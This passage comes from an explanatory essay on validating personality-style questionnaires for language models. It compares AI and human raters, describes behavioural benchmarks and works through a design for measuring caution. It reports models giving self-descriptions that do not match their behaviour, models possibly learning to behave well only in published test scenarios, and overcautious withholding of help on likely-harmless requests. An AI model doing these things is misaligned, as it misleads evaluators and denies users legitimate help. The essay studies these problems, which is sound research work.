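Researchers often have a language model rate other models' replies because human raters are slow and expensive. In Contreras, the responsiveness scale had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but 0.18 with human ratings, so it would have looked valid if the study had used only AI judges.

Suppose self-reports, AI ratings and human ratings had only responsiveness in common, and their correlations with it were *a*, *b* and *c*. Self-reports would then correlate *ab* with AI ratings and *ac* with human ratings, and AI ratings would correlate *bc* with human ratings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve AI ratings gives *ab*²*c*, which cannot exceed *ac* when *a*, *b* and *c* are all positive. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31. The observed correlation is lower,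 at 0.18, as it would be if models describing themselves and models judging others shared an idea of good assistance that people do not share. With only 25 models, the shortfall could still be chance.

Contreras tested whether easily counted features explained the agreement between self-reports and AI ratings. With length, formatting and exclamation marks held constant, the correlation was 0.67, so those features do not explain the agreement. The AI judges did rely on length when rating verbosity, where their ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

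Using several judge models does not solve the problem if they all learned the same standard. Contreras used three from different companies and never let one rate a model from its own company. This prevents judges from favouring their own company's models, but it does not remove a standard that all three share. A researcher can detect a shared standard only by comparing the judges' ratings with people's ratings of the same replies, for the particular quality being measured.

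### Parallel forms, fresh items and balanced keys

The usual remedy for memorised test items is to change them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets out six stages, from defining the claim to reporting its limits. Lin requires reworded parallel forms of the test, and evidence on how the model arrives at its answers, for any study that describes a model's own character. Lin also asks researchers to record each model's version, the date of testing and, where known, the date its training data ended. Researchers can use that last date to establish that an item is newer than the training data, instead of inferring this from the model's failure to recite the item.

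Similar scores on two forms of a test show only that the scores do not depend on the exact wording, so Lin also discusses small changes to the situation described. In one test of whether GPT-4 could track a person's false belief, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. Rewording the test without changing its meaning might not have revealed this failure.

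AA-Symmetry, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model's decision holds when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. Negation is more demanding because the model has to give the opposite answer to express the same decision. Passing shows only that the model is consistent, and it could be consistently describing an ideal assistant rather than itself.

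Researchers can generate new items for each study, often with a language model. If the items are newer than every model tested, the models cannot have stored answers to them. But when a model writes the items, they may misrepresent the trait. If it equates caution with adding disclaimers, for example, the items will measure disclaimers, and models with similar training will answer them coherently. People who know the construct have to check the items before any model answers them.

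Balanced keying addresses the tendency to choose high or low numbers, which Meyer and colleagues found to explain most of the differences between models. It does not prevent recall or flattery. In Contreras's data, the full extraversion scale of the BFI-44 had an alpha of 0.17 across the 25 models, while its forward-keyed items alone had an alpha of 0.93. Contreras used the forward-keyed items in later comparisons, so any tendency to agree still affects those scores. The new boldness and verbosity scales also ended up with few reverse-keyed items because the factor analysis discarded many of them, although about half of the original statements were reverse-keyed. Researchers therefore have to check the balance again after selecting items.

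### Predictions, scoring rules and blind raters

Registering a prediction before collecting data prevents a researcher from later adjusting it to fit the results. To prevent recall as well, the researcher must predict a result that hasn't been published and keep the registration sealed until testing ends, since a public one could enter a model's training data. It also helps if the prediction is hard to guess. A prediction that a particular group of models will be cautious about medicine but relaxed about money is harder to guess than one that cautious assistants will refuse more requests.

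Contreras registered the study in advance and listed the departures from the plan, including one in how the number of factors was chosen. The registered rule gave 19 factors, many of them small and probably due to wording, and Contreras chose five after comparing several solutions. That choice is defensible, but it means the five-factor structure was not predicted in advance.

The scoring rule also needs testing. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras averaged the items of each factor without reversing those that counted against it. For guardedness, the faulty score correlated −0.42 with the correct one. The faulty version had shown a positive correlation between self-reported guardedness and behaviour, which disappeared after the correction. Registering the faulty program would have preserved the error. A researcher can catch such an error by making up answers for an extremely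 cautious respondent and checking that they produce the highest score.

Raters can also bring in outside knowledge. Someone who knows that a reply came from a model with a cautious reputation may see caution in it, and that reputation may also have shaped the model's self-description through its training data. The rating and the self-description would then agree for a reason unrelated to the reply. Hiding the model's name and questionnaire score from raters removes most of this problem, though a frequent user may recognise a model's style. Blind raters can still disagree about what a word means. In Contreras's study, agreement between people on single replies was 0.43 for guardedness but only 0.18 for responsiveness, where 1 is perfect agreement.

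### Scoring what models do

Some researchers have dropped self-report. *Your LLM, Your Style* uses established human traits only to decide which situations to cover, then reports the model's pattern of choices without scoring it on those traits. This keeps the breadth of the older tests without assuming that models differ from one another in the same ways people do.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice. They collected 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and removed those that could not apply to an adviser, such as sweating when anxious. A language model wrote 16 scenarios for each of the remaining 155 statements, and each scenario had two actions, one that fits the statement and one that opposes it. Three people checked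 every scenario, and all three approved 2,262 of them. Ten more people chose the better action in each. The researchers collected 20 free-form replies per scenario from 25 models, and a judge model matched each reply to one of the two actions.

This is much easier for an AI judge than rating responsiveness, because the judge only has to recognise which action the reply recommends. The judge was right in all 100 cases the researchers checked by hand, so its error rate is unlikely to be above about 3%.

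Models often described themselves as low in impulsiveness and then recommended impulsive actions. Their advice also varied little. On scenarios where people were evenly split, repeated replies from one model agreed more than 91% of the time on average, and ten models from different families agreed at least 83% of the time. If the ten models had chosen at random, the larger group would have averaged 62% of the models. This uniformity makes it hard to measure differences between models, which requires scenarios on which they disagree.

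The models may not follow their own advice. A model could recommend patience to a user, for example, but act hastily when carrying out a task itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues also told the models to commit to one action, because the models often hedged otherwise. The scores therefore describe the advice models give when users insist on a clear answer.

Longer conversations come closer to ordinary use. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues defined 809 behaviours that help or harm users and ran 48,540 conversations between simulated users and ten models, six for each combination of behaviour and model. An AI judge decided whether the behaviour occurred, and its verdict matched that of the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The reported kappa of 0.667 implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement.

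A judge that errs in one case out of six matters little if the errors affect all models equally, but a judge that favours one model's style would distort the ranking. The rankings also changed with the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each behaviour, so a single overall score would be a poor summary of a model's character, even though none of the evidence comes from self-report.

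Artificial Analysis's AA-PersonalityBench, from October 2026, scores the style of models' answers, so knowing the key to a personality questionnaire would not help a model much. To treat style as evidence of a trait, researchers would also need to show that the style persists across tasks and that people who read the answers see the trait too. A model can write warmly while giving the user bad advice.

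If developers train a model on the published scenarios of a behavioural test, the model may learn to behave well only in those scenarios.

### A test of caution, from definition to verdict

The following design combines these remedies. The thresholds are illustrative, but a researcher would have to fix some such numbers before testing.

The construct is caution, the tendency to withhold or restrict help when a request could be harmful but is most likely harmless. A typical case is someone asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The definition excludes refusing plainly dangerous requests, which most developers want models to do, and adding disclaimers to a full answer, which is closer to verbosity. It covers only single questions in English from ordinary users, so the results would not apply to long tasks.

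The researcher writes 40 statements on five subjects: medicine, household chemicals, computer security, law and money. Each subject has four forward-keyed statements, such as "I ask what a question about medicines is for before answering it", and four reverse-keyed ones, such as "I answer questions about medicines straight away". The researcher divides the statements into two forms of 20, each covering all five subjects with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements. People who know the definition check every statement.

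All the statements are newer than the training data of the 60 models to be tested. To check for contamination, the researcher also hides one word in each statement and asks the models to supply it. The two forms should give similar success rates. In the first round, this check mainly provides a baseline. If one form later leaks, its success rate should rise above the other's.

**The rival measure.** Each model also answers the same statements on behalf of "a typical AI assistant", in separate conversations. This measures its general picture of assistants. If *s* is the self-report, *t* the answer for a typical assistant and *b* the observed behaviour, the correlation between self-report and behaviour with the general picture held constant is

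*r*ₛᵦ.ₜ = (*r*ₛᵦ − *r*ₛₜ*r*ₜᵦ)/√((1 − *r*ₛₜ²)(1 − *r*ₜᵦ²))

where the subscript β stands for behaviour. Suppose self-reports correlate 0.45 with behaviour and 0.70 with the answers for a typical assistant, and those answers correlate 0.55 with behaviour. The result is (0.45 − 0.385)/√(0.51 × 0.6975) = 0.11. The self-report would look like a success at 0.45, yet asking the model about itself would have added almost nothing to asking it about assistants in general.

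The behavioural criterion is how guarded a model's replies are in new conversations that do not include the questionnaire. Every model answers 45 ambiguous requests and 15 plainly harmless ones, and two people rate each reply without seeing the model's name or scores. Counting typical refusal phrases would take less work, but Contreras found that such counts correlated −0.42 with people's ratings of guardedness, probably because the phrases matched polite deflections. The harmless requests identify models that are unhelpful in general.

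The number of ratings follows from the reliability required. Contreras had a median of 37 ratings per model and a reliability of 0.62 for guardedness. Multiplying the number of equally good ratings by *n* changes a reliability *R* to

*nR*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*R*)

The ambiguous requests provide 90 ratings per model, so *n* is 90/37 = 2.43 and the expected reliability is 0.80. Including the harmless requests, 60 models need 7,200 ratings. Contreras paid each rater $2.50 to rate six replies, and at that rate the ratings would cost $3,000.

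The researcher decides that a correlation of 0.20 or less between self-report and behaviour would be too weak to be useful, and that a good test should reach 0.50. With 60 models, the 95% interval extends about 0.26 on either side of the observed correlation after the usual transformation (Fisher's *z*). An observed correlation of at least 0.44 therefore puts the whole interval above 0.20, and one of 0.28 or less puts it all below 0.50.

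| Registered check | Required result | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two forms | 0.80 or more | scores depend on particular statements |
| Correlation between raw forward and reverse averages | −0.50 or lower | response bias makes up more than a quarter of the differences |
| Correlation of self-report with rated caution | 0.44 or more | at 0.28 or less, the score is not a useful measure of caution; in between, the study is undecided |
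| The same, with the picture of a typical assistant held constant | 0.26 or more | the score may reflect a general idea of assistants |

Forms that correlate 0.80 have a combined reliability of 0.89, so the highest correlation the questionnaire could show with the ratings is √(0.89 × 0.80) = 0.84. An observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.25/0.84 = 0.30, so noisy measurement would not explain the failure. If the real correlation before correction were 0.55, the study would observe a correlation of at least 0.44 about 86% of the time.

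These calculations treat the models as unrelated, but models from one developer resemble one another. The real intervals would therefore be wider, and the researcher should estimate them by resampling whole developers. Contreras estimated that about 50 models were needed to confirm a correlation of 0.40, and finding even 60 that differ enough may be difficult.

Passing all four checks would show that the score predicts caution, but not that caution causes the score. To test causation, a researcher can train two copies of an open model. The first is trained on more cautious replies, with no text in which a model describes itself. The second is trained only on statements that it is a cautious assistant. If the questionnaire score depends on behavior, it should rise in the first copy. If it rises only in the second, while that copy answers ambiguous requests as before, the questionnaire measures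 a learned self-description. Lin advises researchers to rename a construct that fails validation, and "self-described caution" would then be the accurate name.

A developer who only wanted to predict refusals could skip the questionnaire and use the rated replies. Specific questions about intentions, like those in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, would be a sensible alternative to test against the same ratings.

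### The cost of secrecy

Every remedy that depends on new material becomes less effective once the material is public. Contreras released the 100 retained items, the scoring code and all the ratings, and Taubenfeld and colleagues released their scenarios. These releases let other researchers check for mistakes, and the corrected scoring of guardedness shows that such checks are necessary. But later models may have trained on the items and on the finding that models' self-reports are inaccurate.

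Testers of AI skills increasingly keep their questions or answers private. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that 60% of the latest version of its Intelligence Index, which combines many skill tests, is based on private test sets or withheld answers, a majority for the first time. Artificial Analysis also removed publicly released questions from its test of factual knowledge.

Researchers can publish the questions of a skill test and keep the answers private. A personality test has no correct answers to withhold, so they have to hide the items themselves, and outsiders cannot check whether the items on a caution scale are actually about disclaimers, whether the keying is balanced or whether a translation changed the meaning. Outsiders have to take the evidence from test content on trust, possibly from a company that sells the test. Secrecy is also incomplete, because a researcher who tests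 a commercial model sends the items to its developer's computers.

A partial solution is to publish the definition, the plan for writing items and a few examples, and let independent reviewers inspect the rest under confidentiality. The researcher can also release one form and keep its parallel form secret. Later models then show how much publication matters. In this example, the average caution scores are invented:

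| | Published form | Secret form |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained before publication | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Models trained after publication | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Among the older models, the published form gives scores 0.1 higher than the secret form for reasons unrelated to publication. Among the newer models the gap is 0.5, so the estimated effect of publication is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points. The rise of 0.1 on the secret form may reflect a real change in how newer models describe themselves. It could also have occurred because models trained on the published form learned something general about how to answer questions on caution, in which case 0.4 would be an underestimate. To find out which explanation is right, the researcher would need a new form written to a different plan.
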